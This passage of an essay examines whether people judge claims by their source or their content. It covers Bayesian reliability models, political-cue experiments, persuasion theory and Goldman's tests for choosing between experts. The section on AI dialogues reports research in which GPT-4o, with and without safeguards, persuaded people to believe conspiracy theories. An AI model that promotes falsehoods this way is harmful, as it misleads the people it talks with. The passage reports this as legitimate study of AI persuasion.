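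In this model a source gains standing when h is greater than a and loses it when h is smaller. A source who reports something improbable need not lose standing, as McGrew shows in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*. Suppose a witness who tells the truth three times in four announces the winner of a fair lottery with 100 tickets. The ticket he names had only a 1 per cent chance of winning, but naming it does not count against him, because every other answer was equally improbable. In Bovens and Hartmann's terms, h equals a, because a randomiser would also name that ticket 1 per cent of the time. His report raises the ticket's probability from 0.01 to 0.75. If an equally reliable witness then names a different ticket, the probability that this second witness is telling the truth falls from 0.75 to 0.43, because the listener already favours the first ticket. Even so, his report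 raises his ticket's probability from about 0.003 to 0.43.

McGrew distinguishes claims that are improbable merely because they are specific from claims that are improbable for their type. The claim that a neighbour was walking a collie called Daisy is of the first kind, and the claim that the neighbour was walking an elephant is of the second. Cochrane's estimate of 0.24 teeth is improbable only because it is specific, so its exactness is no reason to trust Cochrane less.

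McGrew also works out what happens when the witness has a motive to lie. The announcer's brother holds ticket 1 and has threatened her to make her name it. She has scruples and fears the law, so she would still tell the truth about three times in four, but four in ten of her lies or mistakes would favour him. If she names his ticket, the probability that it won rises from 0.01 to only 0.08, compared with 0.83 for any other ticket she names. People seem to reason in much the same way about politics. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* describes two studies in which political sources persuaded people more when they made claims that went against their own leanings.

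### Do people revise in both directions?

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether ordinary people use the source to judge the claim and the claim to judge the source. They also set out to compare two accounts of unreliable sources. In Bovens and Hartmann's account, a source can be no worse than uninformative. In Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model, a source can also be anti-reliable, meaning that its reports tend to be the opposite of the truth. An anti-reliable source has a likelihood ratio below 1, so its endorsement counts against a claim. If a used-car dealer praises the better car 30 per cent of the time and the worse one 60 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.5, and a buyer who thought a car had a 0.5 probability of being the better one should lower that to 0.33 when the dealer praises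 it.

In the opening experiment, 99 people, most of them recruited through mailing lists at Lund University, rated how convincing six short claims were on a scale from 0 to 10. They then learned who had made each claim and rated it again. For example, some read that one of the best remedies for a severe cough is plenty to drink, while others read that it is valium, and the speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Ratings rose by an average of 1.84 points when the source was reliable and fell by 0.72 points when it was not. A separate group of 131 people rated the source before and after reading the claim. Their ratings of the source rose by 0.45 points when the claim was expected and fell by 1.12 points when it was unexpected.

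Collins and colleagues repeated both tests with 79 people each on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Reliable sources now raised ratings of the claims by 2.23 points, and unreliable ones lowered them by 1.73. Expected claims again improved a source's standing, by 0.51 points. Unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.20, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.64 to 0.22, so it is unclear whether they had any effect.

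A last experiment, with 416 people, tested whether people revise their view of a source even when no researcher asks them to rate it. The experiment never mentioned reliability. Some participants read that Michael, a nurse specialist, had told someone that drinking plenty was good for a cough, and others read that he had said this of valium. In both versions, he later said that a new medicine called Fluentem could prevent heart attacks and strokes, and participants rated only this later claim. Across this and similar stories, the average rating was 0.64 points higher after an expected opening claim than after an unexpected one (interval 0.24 to 1.05). Comparisons with a group who read no opening claim were inconclusive.

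So people do judge sources by what they say, even without prompting. The effect is modest on a ten-point scale, and the evidence is stronger for a gap between expected and unexpected claims than for a penalty on unexpected claims alone. Participants did not know the unexpected claims to be false, since they initially rated them 2.96 and 4.31 on average, so a source can lose credit for an error it may not have made.

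The evidence for anti-reliability is weaker than it looks. Participants gave their initial rating before they knew who was speaking, and they may have assumed it was someone ordinary. If so, they could have lowered their rating on learning that the speaker was a drug addict because they trusted him less than the person they had imagined, without treating his word as evidence that the claim was false.

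### How reasonable people can grow apart

Polarisation can be rational, though psychologists have often treated it as a symptom of bias. In a well-known experiment recounted in *Knowledge through social networks*, Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two articles, one purporting to show that it deters crime and the other that it does not. After reading the same mixed evidence, the two groups moved further apart. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that two people who follow Bayes' rule can sometimes move apart in this way if their background beliefs differ.

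People can draw opposite conclusions from the same statement just because they hold different beliefs about its source. Suppose two residents are both at 0.5 on whether fluoridation is safe, and a federal agency says that it is. One thinks the agency gets such questions right 70 per cent of the time. The other thinks industry has captured it and that it is right only 30 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 7/3 for the first and 3/7 for the second, so they move to 0.7 and 0.3. Further reassurances from the agency would widen the gap. After five, if both residents treat them as independent and keep their trust fixed, they end up at about 0.99 and 0.01, and neither has made a mistake in the arithmetic.

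Distrust can also work on evidence that a source passes on. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) uses a formula for a listener who is unsure that the reported evidence E is real:

new probability of H = P(H | E) × P(E is real) + P(H | not E) × P(E is not real).

Suppose a listener would give a claim a probability of 0.8 if a study had found a particular result and 0.3 if it had not. She thinks the result is 40 per cent likely, so she gives the claim 0.5. If someone she trusts reports the result and she becomes 90 per cent sure that it is real, she moves to 0.75. If someone she distrusts reports it and she then thinks it only 20 per cent likely to be real, she falls to 0.40, because his report has made her think the result less likely than before. O'Connor and Weatherall have also modelled people who ignore a source once they distrust it so much that its reports would otherwise move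 them in the opposite direction.

People may trust a source more when it agrees with them, as they do in Bovens and Hartmann's model and in some of the simulations that *Scientific Polarization* (2017) discusses. If so, they discount sources that disagree with them and are less likely to change their minds. Collins and colleagues note that simulated societies whose members follow Olsson and Angere's model typically split into opposed camps.

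The residents reasoned correctly from what they believed about the agency, but at least one of them was badly wrong about it, and the calculation does not make that belief reasonable. These models also cannot excuse predictable polarisation. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that a standard Bayesian's present opinion must equal the average of the opinions she expects to have later. For example, the resident with the 90 per cent toxicologist expects him to say "true" with probability 0.26, which would take her to 0.69, and "false" with probability 0.74, which would take her to 0.03. The average, weighted by those probabilities, is the 0.2 she started with.

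A standard Bayesian can therefore expect to change her mind but cannot predict in which direction. Yet Dorst observes in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people live and work among the like-minded and can often foresee where their opinions will drift. Someone who knows that a year of watching one channel will make her more hostile to fluoride should, by the standard rule, either become more hostile today or discount what she hears. Dorst concludes that the standard rule is too strict and that predictable polarisation can be rational. It is also possible that these people are not fully rational. Either way, differences in trust can explain how two people diverge on the same evidence, but not how a standard Bayesian could predict the direction of her own drift. Danenberg (2025) finds in *Bayesian Polarization* that public information can drive Bayesians to opposite extremes on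 every issue considered separately, but that some stronger forms of polarisation are inconsistent with Bayes' rule.

### What the models leave out

A resident rarely has the numbers needed to calculate the likelihood ratio. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, distinguish two ways to estimate a source's reliability. One is to compare its past reports with what turned out to be true, as the makers of a pregnancy test can. The other is to compare its reports with what one already believes, as both residents did with the stranger at the council meeting. For many public questions, only the second is available, because nobody announces the right answer afterwards.

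Merdes and colleagues used simulations to test how well listeners do when they revise their trust in a source based on its reports. Each simulated listener heard ten reports on a claim from a single source, whose true accuracy ranged from always wrong to always right, with 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. Listeners began with a trust of about two thirds. Some revised it after each report, using either Bovens and Hartmann's model or Olsson's, while others kept it fixed. Those who revised their trust were hardly more accurate than those who didn't, and none of them coped with a consistent liar. A mildly trusting listener who revises their trust hears ten reports that fit together, becomes convinced of the falsehood, and decides that the liar is an excellent source. Knowing in advance how often such claims are true helped Olsson's listeners spot some liars. But when the claims were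 nearly always true or nearly always false, listeners relied so heavily on that knowledge that they almost ignored the reports.

If people revise their trust one report at a time, two listeners who hear the same reports in different orders can end up with different beliefs, which is hard to defend as rational. A listener could avoid this by remembering every report and recalculating from the beginning each time, but hardly anyone could do that.

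Bovens and Hartmann's model is also unrealistic about people. McGrew objects that hardly any real witness is perfect, and that an imperfect witness's mistakes are not random, since he may have poor eyesight or a grudge. If the model treats a source's reports on one question together, a single contradiction proves that the source is a randomiser, whereas most people would assume it was a slip. McGrew's own examples assume that the witness has to say something, but public sources can keep quiet. A newspaper that reports only the studies that suit it may never print a false sentence. To interpret its reports, a reader would need to know how often it leaves studies out.

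Bayes' rule can therefore show what follows from an estimate of a source's reliability, but, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge, it does not supply the estimate. The estimate has to come from evidence about the source, such as its record, credentials or interests. Goldman tries to identify which evidence of this sort a novice could use, and lists five kinds.

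## Do people in fact judge the source rather than the claim?

Evidence about a source's record or interests can help a resident only if she pays attention to sources. The strong form of the central claim is that most people pay attention to little else on most public questions. Psychologists have usually tested this by showing different people the same message under different names. Because everyone reads the same content, this design can show that the name matters but can't show whether the content does too. Comparing the two requires varying the argument or the policy as well, and researchers who have done so report much more mixed results.

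### The same words under different names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles on current controversies. Each article had two versions, which drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts, and each version ended by naming a source that most students trusted or one that few did. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 per cent of students rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1 per cent rated trustworthy. Only 61 students attended all three sessions (before reading, just after and four weeks later), which left 122 readings for each kind of source.

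Under trusted names, students moved towards the article's conclusion in a net 28 of the 122 readings, or 23 per cent. Under distrusted names, they did so in a net 8, or 6.6 per cent. They scored about equally well on a quiz about the facts in both, so they had not simply ignored the distrusted articles. But the name affected what they thought of the reasoning. Among students who already agreed with an article, 72 per cent thought the facts justified its conclusion when the name was trusted, and 51 per cent when it was not. Prior opinion mattered about as much, since only 50 per cent of students who had not agreed beforehand thought the facts justified the conclusion under a trusted name.

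Four weeks later the gap had closed, with a net change of about 15 readings for trusted sources and 17 for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss called the delayed gain for distrusted sources a "sleeper effect" and suggested that students had remembered the content but no longer connected it with *Pravda*, which they distrusted as much as ever. Later researchers often found that trusted sources lost their advantage but distrusted sources gained little. Either way, a source can strongly affect people's opinions on the day they read a claim but hardly at all a month later, when they may be voting.

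The experiment had no anonymous articles, so it cannot show whether Oppenheimer's name increased belief or *Pravda*'s reduced it. It also had no bad arguments, so it cannot show whether the students would have noticed one.

Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, went further and used passages with no meaningful content. They showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two pieces of impressive-sounding nonsense, one credited to a scientist and the other to a spiritual guru. On a seven-point credibility scale, people rated the scientist's passage 0.70 points higher on average (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 0.79). It was rated higher in every country, though the gap was smaller among religious people. About 76 per cent of participants rated the scientist's passage at or above the midpoint, compared with 55 per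 cent for the guru's.

This result may not show gullibility. The median rating was the midpoint, which many participants may have used to say that they couldn't tell, and they had nothing to gain from being right. A reader who cannot make sense of a passage has little except the source to go on, and can reasonably suppose that a scientist's obscure remark is more likely to mean something than a guru's. Hoogeveen and colleagues also varied the photograph and the background (a chalkboard or stars) along with the profession, so they cannot say which of these affected the ratings. Because no passage made sense, they also could not measure how much a good argument would have mattered.

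### Party labels and policies

Party labels allow a better test, because a researcher can change a policy and its supporters separately. Cohen (2003) invented two welfare programmes for *Party Over Policy*. The generous one paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added medical insurance, housing subsidies, job training and college tuition. The stringent one paid $250, offered only partial insurance and stopped after 18 months. The 72 students in his first study were committed liberals and conservatives, and each read about one programme in what looked like a newspaper report. In the report, 95 per cent of one party's members in the House of Representatives supported the programme, compared with 10 per cent of the other's.

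Liberals rated a programme at 5.46 out of 7 if Democrats backed it and 3.15 if Republicans did. Conservatives rated a programme at 5.49 if Republicans backed it and 2.69 if Democrats did. Neither group showed an overall preference for the programme that fitted its ideology. Without party labels, students easily told the programmes apart. In a second study, 54 liberals preferred the generous programme by 4.75 to 3.31 when they saw no labels. When told that Democrats supported the stringent programme and Republicans the generous one, the liberals preferred the stringent one by 5.00 to 3.20. In a third study, conservatives reversed their preferences in the same way, even when they saw both programmes side by side.

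The students had read carefully, since those who saw labels in the third study recalled as many details as those who did not. They also did not think they were following their party. In the first study, they rated the details of the proposal as a strong influence on their opinion (5.71 out of 7) and the views of the typical Democrat or Republican as a weak one (3.25). Cohen's explanation is that a party's support changes what people think a policy is. A Democrat who learns that nearly all House Democrats want a harsh welfare bill may suppose that it has merits the newspaper left out, or may start to see it as a way to help people into work.

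Cohen tested a few dozen students at a time, chosen for their strong views. The reports in his first study also quoted politicians' arguments, which may have influenced some students. When he removed the quotations and told 29 liberals only the percentages, learning that Democrats opposed the generous programme still lowered its rating from 5.20, with no label, to 4.07. The party label therefore affected ratings even without the quotations, although this comparison cannot show how much the quotations had added.

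Content also had some effect in Cohen's data. Students on both political sides liked a programme better when its supporters were unexpected. With Republican backing, the generous programme had an average rating of 4.94 and the stringent one 3.70. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst found something similar when they compared real speeches on immigration by Barack Obama and Donald Trump with recordings of an actor speaking the same words. The president's identity added to the effect of the words only when he said something unexpected to members of his own party.

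The political scientist John Bullock challenged Cohen's conclusion in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011). In two survey experiments on health-care policy, he varied both the content of a proposal and the parties' positions on it, and gave people a fair amount of detail about what the proposal would do. Their opinions depended at least as much on the details as on the party cues, and the cues did not stop them from thinking about the policy. But Bullock himself notes that people rarely have even a little information about policies, so the way participants formed their opinions may be quite different from the way most people do.

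Other experiments help explain why party labels matter so much in some cases and so little in others. In research described by LSE (2019), Democrats supported whichever of a sales tax or an income tax their party backed, until they learned that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. Party cues also had less effect when a policy's ideological meaning was obvious. Barber and Pope, in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, ran an experiment with statements by Trump, who had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. They found that strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him in either direction. Cohen had found no such effect of knowledge, but he measured only how much students said they knew about welfare.

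A party cue could still do harm if it stopped people listening to arguments from the other side. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this with 24 issues and 48 messages in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. They surveyed more than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden, as two of them explain in MIT IDE's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*. Before giving an opinion, each participant saw their leader's position, an argument against it, both or neither. For example, a Trump voter might learn that Trump had endorsed waterboarding terrorist suspects, and also read that a Senate report found such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence.

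Both the cue and the argument moved opinions, and the argument moved them about as much whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed. People seemed to add the two together, as a Bayesian would with two independent pieces of evidence. Brailey and Kelly, in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the result. It contradicts the view that people who follow a label stop listening to arguments, but not Cohen's finding that labels have large effects. It does not show that the arguments were good or that people judged them well, because the original study compared having an argument with having none.

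The same contrast appeared with a decision that had real consequences, whether to get a COVID-19 vaccine. *Endorsements vs. information* reports that in October 2020, Trump's endorsement of a vaccine attracted Republicans and put off Democrats. By April 2021, endorsements by Obama and Biden put off unvaccinated people in both parties. But information about how well the vaccines worked raised people's intention to get one by similar amounts across the political spectrum. The experimenters measured only intentions, not whether people got vaccinated.

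### Why a publisher's name may add nothing

Source labels sometimes have no visible effect. In *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) showed 562 Americans 24 headlines from social media, half true and half false. Some participants saw no publisher, some saw its web address in small grey type, and others saw a banner with its logo. The publisher's name made no significant difference to how well people told true headlines from false ones, or to which they said they would share. A second experiment with 1,845 people again found no effect from the banner.

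Dias and colleagues found that headlines from more trusted publishers usually seemed more plausible even to people who didn't know the source. The correlation between trust and plausibility was 0.73 for the original 24 headlines and about 0.5 for a broader set of 600. A reader who finds a headline absurd therefore learns little from seeing that it came from a disreputable website, which makes it harder to conclude that people judge headlines by content rather than source.

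The publisher's name did matter when its reputation conflicted with the plausibility of the headline. In a further experiment with 2,007 people, naming a distrusted publisher made plausible headlines seem less accurate, and naming a mainstream publisher made implausible headlines seem more accurate. Knowing the publisher did not always improve people's judgement. The researchers checked 120 plausible headlines from distrusted publishers and found that 65 were entirely true and 34 were partly or wholly false, with no clear evidence about the other 21. A reader who distrusted them all because of their source would have doubted more true headlines than false ones. That balance depends on what these publishers printed in 2017 and 2018, and it would shift if they got better at writing plausible falsehoods.

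### Two routes to persuasion

Psychologists have long explained such mixed results by supposing that people can process a message in two ways. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people who are motivated and able to think about a message take the central route and respond to the quality of its arguments. Others take the peripheral route and respond to cues such as the speaker's expertise. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction but emphasises that people can do both at once.

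Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman supplied the best-known evidence in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981). They played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recorded proposal that all final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive examination in their main subject. Some heard that the change might come the following year, and others that it would come in ten years, after they had left. The researchers also varied whether the arguments were strong or weak and whether the proposal came from a national commission under a Princeton professor or from a class at a local high school. Students who might have to sit the examination responded mainly to the strength of the arguments, while those who would not responded mainly to the source.

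If this holds generally, people are unlikely to judge claims about public questions by their content. Downs's arithmetic implies that a voter has almost no personal reason to think hard about fluoride, much like a student who will graduate before the examination is introduced. A parent who mixes formula with tap water has more reason to think about it, as does a student who will have to sit the examination.

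But the researchers had chosen the "strong" arguments because they prompted favourable thoughts when tested on other students, and the "weak" ones because they prompted unfavourable thoughts. The strong arguments relied on statistics and other evidence, and the weak ones on opinions and anecdotes. A student could notice that difference without being able to tell whether the statistics were right. The experiment therefore shows that students with something at stake prefer arguments that look good, but not that they can recognise a sound one.

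Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson raised another difficulty in *Persuasion by a Single Route* (1999). In most such experiments, the information about the source is short and simple, while the arguments are long and come later. Involved participants may attend to the arguments only because those take more effort. When Kruglanski and Thompson made the information about the source long and complicated, involved participants used it more than uninvolved ones did. They concluded that people use a single process, drawing on whatever evidence seems relevant and is worth the effort of working out. This account fits real deliberation better, since a resident who finds out who paid for a study may be doing harder work than one who follows its argument.

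The two-route models also have trouble explaining party cues. If people follow their party because they haven't thought enough, making them think harder should weaken its influence. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) summarises two large experiments in which Ryan McKay and a colleague tried to make American adults think harder, and separately gave some of them factual details about the policies. The details weakened the influence of the party cue, but the extra effort had no measurable effect. Cohen's results for careful readers are consistent with this. Thinking harder about a policy does little to help people who have only a party label and a headline to go on.

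Defenders of the models can reply that the central route always required ability as well as effort, and that ability includes having the facts. Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran also showed in 1994 that when arguments are ambiguous, a source can influence even people who are thinking carefully, because it affects how they interpret the arguments. These replies are fair, but they make the models much less useful, because a source effect no longer shows that someone was being lazy.

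### Epistemic vigilance

Dan Sperber, Fabrice Clément, Hugo Mercier and colleagues proposed a different account in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), which Mercier extended in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). They argue that if listeners usually lost by believing what others told them, they would have evolved to stop listening. *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated* gives the example of chimpanzees, which usually ignore a person who points to help them find something. Humans accept far more information from one another, which on this account is possible because they have ways of checking it.

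People judge a claim by comparing it with what they already believe, considering any arguments for it, and asking whether the speaker is competent and means well. Mercier says that people are sceptical of claims they find too implausible, and that the source matters most in determining which of the rest they accept. A good argument can persuade people of something they would otherwise have rejected. In laboratory studies, people who confidently give the wrong answer to a logical or mathematical puzzle readily change their minds when someone shows them why it is wrong, whoever that person is.

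This account fits several of the results better than the idea that people judge either the source or the content. Tappin and colleagues found that people used leaders and arguments together. Hoogeveen and colleagues gave people only the source to check, and it affected their judgments. The results of Dias and colleagues fit less neatly. Distrusted publishers lowered belief mainly in plausible headlines, as Mercier would expect, but trusted publishers raised belief mainly in implausible ones. Vigilance theorists can accept this if the headlines were only mildly implausible, as many true news stories are. A reputable newspaper can persuade its readers that a politician has done something surprising, but probably not that he has done something impossible.

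That flexibility is also a weakness. If people weigh plausibility, arguments and sources in whatever proportions the case demands, almost any result fits. Predicting how a particular person will respond requires knowing in advance how plausible they find the claim and how much they trust the speaker. Vigilance also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since someone who rejects true claims because they clash with false beliefs is being vigilant in this sense. Mercier explains part of the resistance to vaccines in this way, because injecting a healthy baby with something derived from a disease sounds like a bad idea to anyone who doesn't know why it works.

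Mercier also cites dozens of experiments in which people changed their minds in the right direction after hearing a good argument, which he describes as "based in fact, some authority that they trust". If an experiment supplies a trusted authority along with a good argument, it can show that people are not stubborn, but not whether the argument or the authority persuaded them.

### Conversations with AI

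Chatbots give researchers a new way to separate the effect of an argument from the effect of its source, because they can hold thousands of similar conversations, answer each person's particular reasons and be labelled however the experimenter chooses. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, while a control group talked to the same model about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction persisted for at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

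People who believe that officials have lied to them for decades are supposed to be especially hard to persuade with arguments. If people judged claims entirely by their source, that would suggest that when talking to an AI weakens such beliefs, it does so because people defer to a machine they take to be neutral or very clever. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human* by telling some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations reduced belief under both labels, with no significant difference between them.

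Source labels made little difference to how much written policy arguments persuaded people. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. They told one group that an AI had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average. Most people believed the label they saw, but it did not significantly change how far their opinions moved.

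These results are evidence against the strong form, but people may see an AI and a policy expert as about equally competent. If so, the two labels should have equal effects even on listeners who judge only by the source. A label that most participants distrusted, like *Pravda*'s in 1951, would be a harder test. AI labels do seem to matter when there is no argument to consider. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, found that the label lowered belief in bare headlines, though by much less than labelling them false did.

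Researchers have also tested what makes these conversations persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the model's instructions and found that it largely failed when told to persuade without facts and evidence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about politics after testing 19 models on 707 issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring messages to the individual added little. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims per conversation, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

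So people responded to evidence, or at least to what looked like it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) then tested whether people respond more to true evidence than to false evidence. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. A version without its usual safeguards raised belief in the theory as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version did about as well. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief.

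### When the source decides

Sources most clearly dominate people's judgments when people have little else to judge by. The message may make no sense to them, as in the study by Hoogeveen and colleagues, or it may be a statement with no supporting detail or argument. They may be choosing between unfamiliar policies, such as two taxes whose effects they don't know, or a policy may have supporters surprising enough to change their idea of what it would do. Low stakes probably increase the influence of sources, though the evidence for this comes largely from students. Sources matter less when people receive relevant details or an argument they can follow. The experiments found this among partisans, conspiracy believers and undergraduates, so it doesn't seem to require unusual people.

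The strong form is therefore false as a general claim about how people think, but it may still be close to the truth about how most people reach most of their political opinions. Experimenters show people policy details they would otherwise never have seen, then ask for an opinion within minutes. A voter who hears only that her party supports a bill behaves like Cohen's students because she is in their position, or a worse one, since they at least had the details of the programme. These experiments cannot measure how often people are in that position, because the experimenter decides what they see.

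People can also misjudge whether they can assess a claim's content. In *The Seduction of Easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) gave lay readers easier and harder versions of scientific arguments on medical topics. Readers of the easier versions were more inclined to accept the claims and rely on their own judgement of them, and felt less need for an expert. Psychologists call this the easiness effect. The simpler wording removed the signs that the subject was difficult without teaching readers enough medicine to evaluate the claims.

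The effect creates a problem for organisations such as Cochrane that write summaries for the public. A resident who struggles with a technical report knows that she needs help, but if she reads that fluoridation leads to "slightly less tooth decay", she understands every word and may feel able to decide whether the reviewers were right. Scharrer and colleagues measured readers' confidence and intentions, so their study doesn't show how many readers would go on to reject good advice. It does show that readers who attend to a claim's content are not always competent to judge it.

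### Arguments the listener cannot check

Most of these experiments count a person who responds to an argument as judging content. This is clearly right for Mercier's puzzles, where the listener can verify each step and the speaker's honesty makes no difference. Few arguments about public questions are like that. For example, some people believe that explosives brought down the World Trade Center, on the grounds that burning jet fuel is not hot enough to melt steel. A standard reply is that steel melts at about 1,500 degrees Celsius but loses around half its strength by 600, so the towers could fall without any steel melting. A listener can see for herself that this answers the objection, but unless she is an engineer, she takes it on somebody's word that steel weakens that much by 600 degrees.

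Someone persuaded by such an argument relies partly on first-order assessment and partly on testimony, because she judges the reasoning herself but accepts the premises from the speaker. If she hasn't considered the speaker at all, her belief rests on something like the default trust that Burge defends. This could explain why Boissin and colleagues found no difference between labels. Participants who give the same default trust to an AI and to an expert will accept the same premises from both and then follow the same argument.

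It also suggests that listeners may be making a mistake when a message with more facts persuades them more. Twenty facts can support a conclusion better than five if they are all true, but a speaker willing to invent five can usually invent twenty. Detail is some evidence of honesty when the speaker would be embarrassed to be caught in a falsehood, but it is weaker evidence when the speaker is a chatbot instructed to persuade, which has no reputation at stake in the conversation.

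In many cases, then, people can judge both the source and the claim. A resident who trusts Cochrane's figure and then weighs it for herself does both. She may be unable to check either the figures or the reasoning in a toxicologist's dose-response model, and then she defers on both, even if she believes she has followed the reasoning. Participants in the 2026 conspiracy experiment considered arguments, answered them and changed their minds, as Kant might have wished, but whether they moved closer to the truth depended mainly on whether the researchers had told the AI model to be accurate.

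## Can non-experts tell which sources deserve trust?

Anyone who accepts a speaker's premises on trust needs a way to choose whom to trust. Goldman asked whether a novice can choose well between two self-described experts who contradict each other. The novice knows too little to rely on her own opinion of the subject and has no time to train. A juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses is in a similar position. He did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how well each can see. Goldman wanted to know whether a novice can make comparable checks on an expert such as a toxicologist.

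Alvin Goldman's "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" lists five kinds of evidence a non-expert could use to choose between rival experts: the arguments the rivals offer, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the rivals' competence (including formal credentials), their interests, and their track records. A person who wants undeserved trust can fake all five to some degree.

### Arguments, allies and credentials

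Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and the novice usually cannot tell how strongly they support the conclusion either. But she can still watch two experts debate. If one rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never manages a rebuttal, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first knows more, even though the novice cannot judge any of the rebuttals.

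He is warier of speed and polish, because lawyers coach witnesses and practised debaters sound well informed. The legal scholar Scott Brewer points out that a confident manner is an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for it, as they do in court. A speaker who doesn't mind making up rebuttals can also produce them easily.

The novice can also count how many other experts take each side. Goldman's proof about copied opinions shows why a count can mislead, and he adds that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them. Campaigners can inflate the count. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, describes the Oregon Petition, whose organisers claimed by 2008 to have 31,072 signatures from scientists who rejected the consensus on global warming. Only about 12 per cent of the signers claimed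 a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher. Six others said they would no longer sign.

Credentials reflect earlier agreement, since examiners award degrees to people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. A degree is therefore no more trustworthy than the field that grants it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had impressive credentials but doubtful expertise.

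People can also exaggerate real credentials. Porter (2024), in *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness*, gives the example of Robert Malone, a doctor who worked on mRNA technology early in his career and later promoted scepticism about vaccines while presenting himself as the technology's inventor. Another specialist credited Malone's early work with raising hopes for mRNA drugs, but said that today's vaccines came from many people's combined efforts. A novice who looked Malone up would find that he had worked on mRNA, and might believe his other claims too. Others instead tell their audience that credentials don't matter. Porter quotes an internet forum whose first rule is that its members are not impressed by anyone's credentials and will think things through for themselves.

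### What the experts stand to gain

A novice should normally prefer an expert who has no reason to mislead over one who does. Goldman thinks such reasons are among the easier things for a novice to find out, and he cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports that non-profit organisations had paid for, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those that drug companies had paid for.

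That gap could arise even if the companies' researchers were honest, because a company may prefer to fund studies of drugs it already expects to do well, or may publish only the good results. Whether the cause is dishonesty or one of these choices, a reader who sees only the published reports should discount a favourable one from a company.

A source's interests can be hard to see. A sponsor can pay through an organisation with a neutral name, and a whole field can share a bias, for example if all its members need the same funders to think their subject important. Goldman thinks novices will find a shared bias harder to detect than an individual's, because the other experts they might consult have it too. Accusations of bias are also easy to make. Both sides of a public dispute often have something to gain, so a novice learns little when each points out the other's interests.

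### Predictions that anyone can check

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. But to know how often the expert has been right, the novice would seem to need the right answers, which she lacks because she is a novice.

His solution is that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. An example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Almost nobody today could say whether that is true without relying on an astronomer, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer keeps making predictions of this kind and they keep coming true, people who know no astronomy can conclude, without understanding her method, that she has some way of knowing things that they don't have.

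Repairs work the same way. A car owner may have no idea why the engine stalls, but he can tell whether it runs after the mechanic finishes. Such successes are especially good evidence of expertise when there were many possible answers. Someone who guesses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten yes-or-no questions right, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the one effective drug out of 10,000 on a single try.

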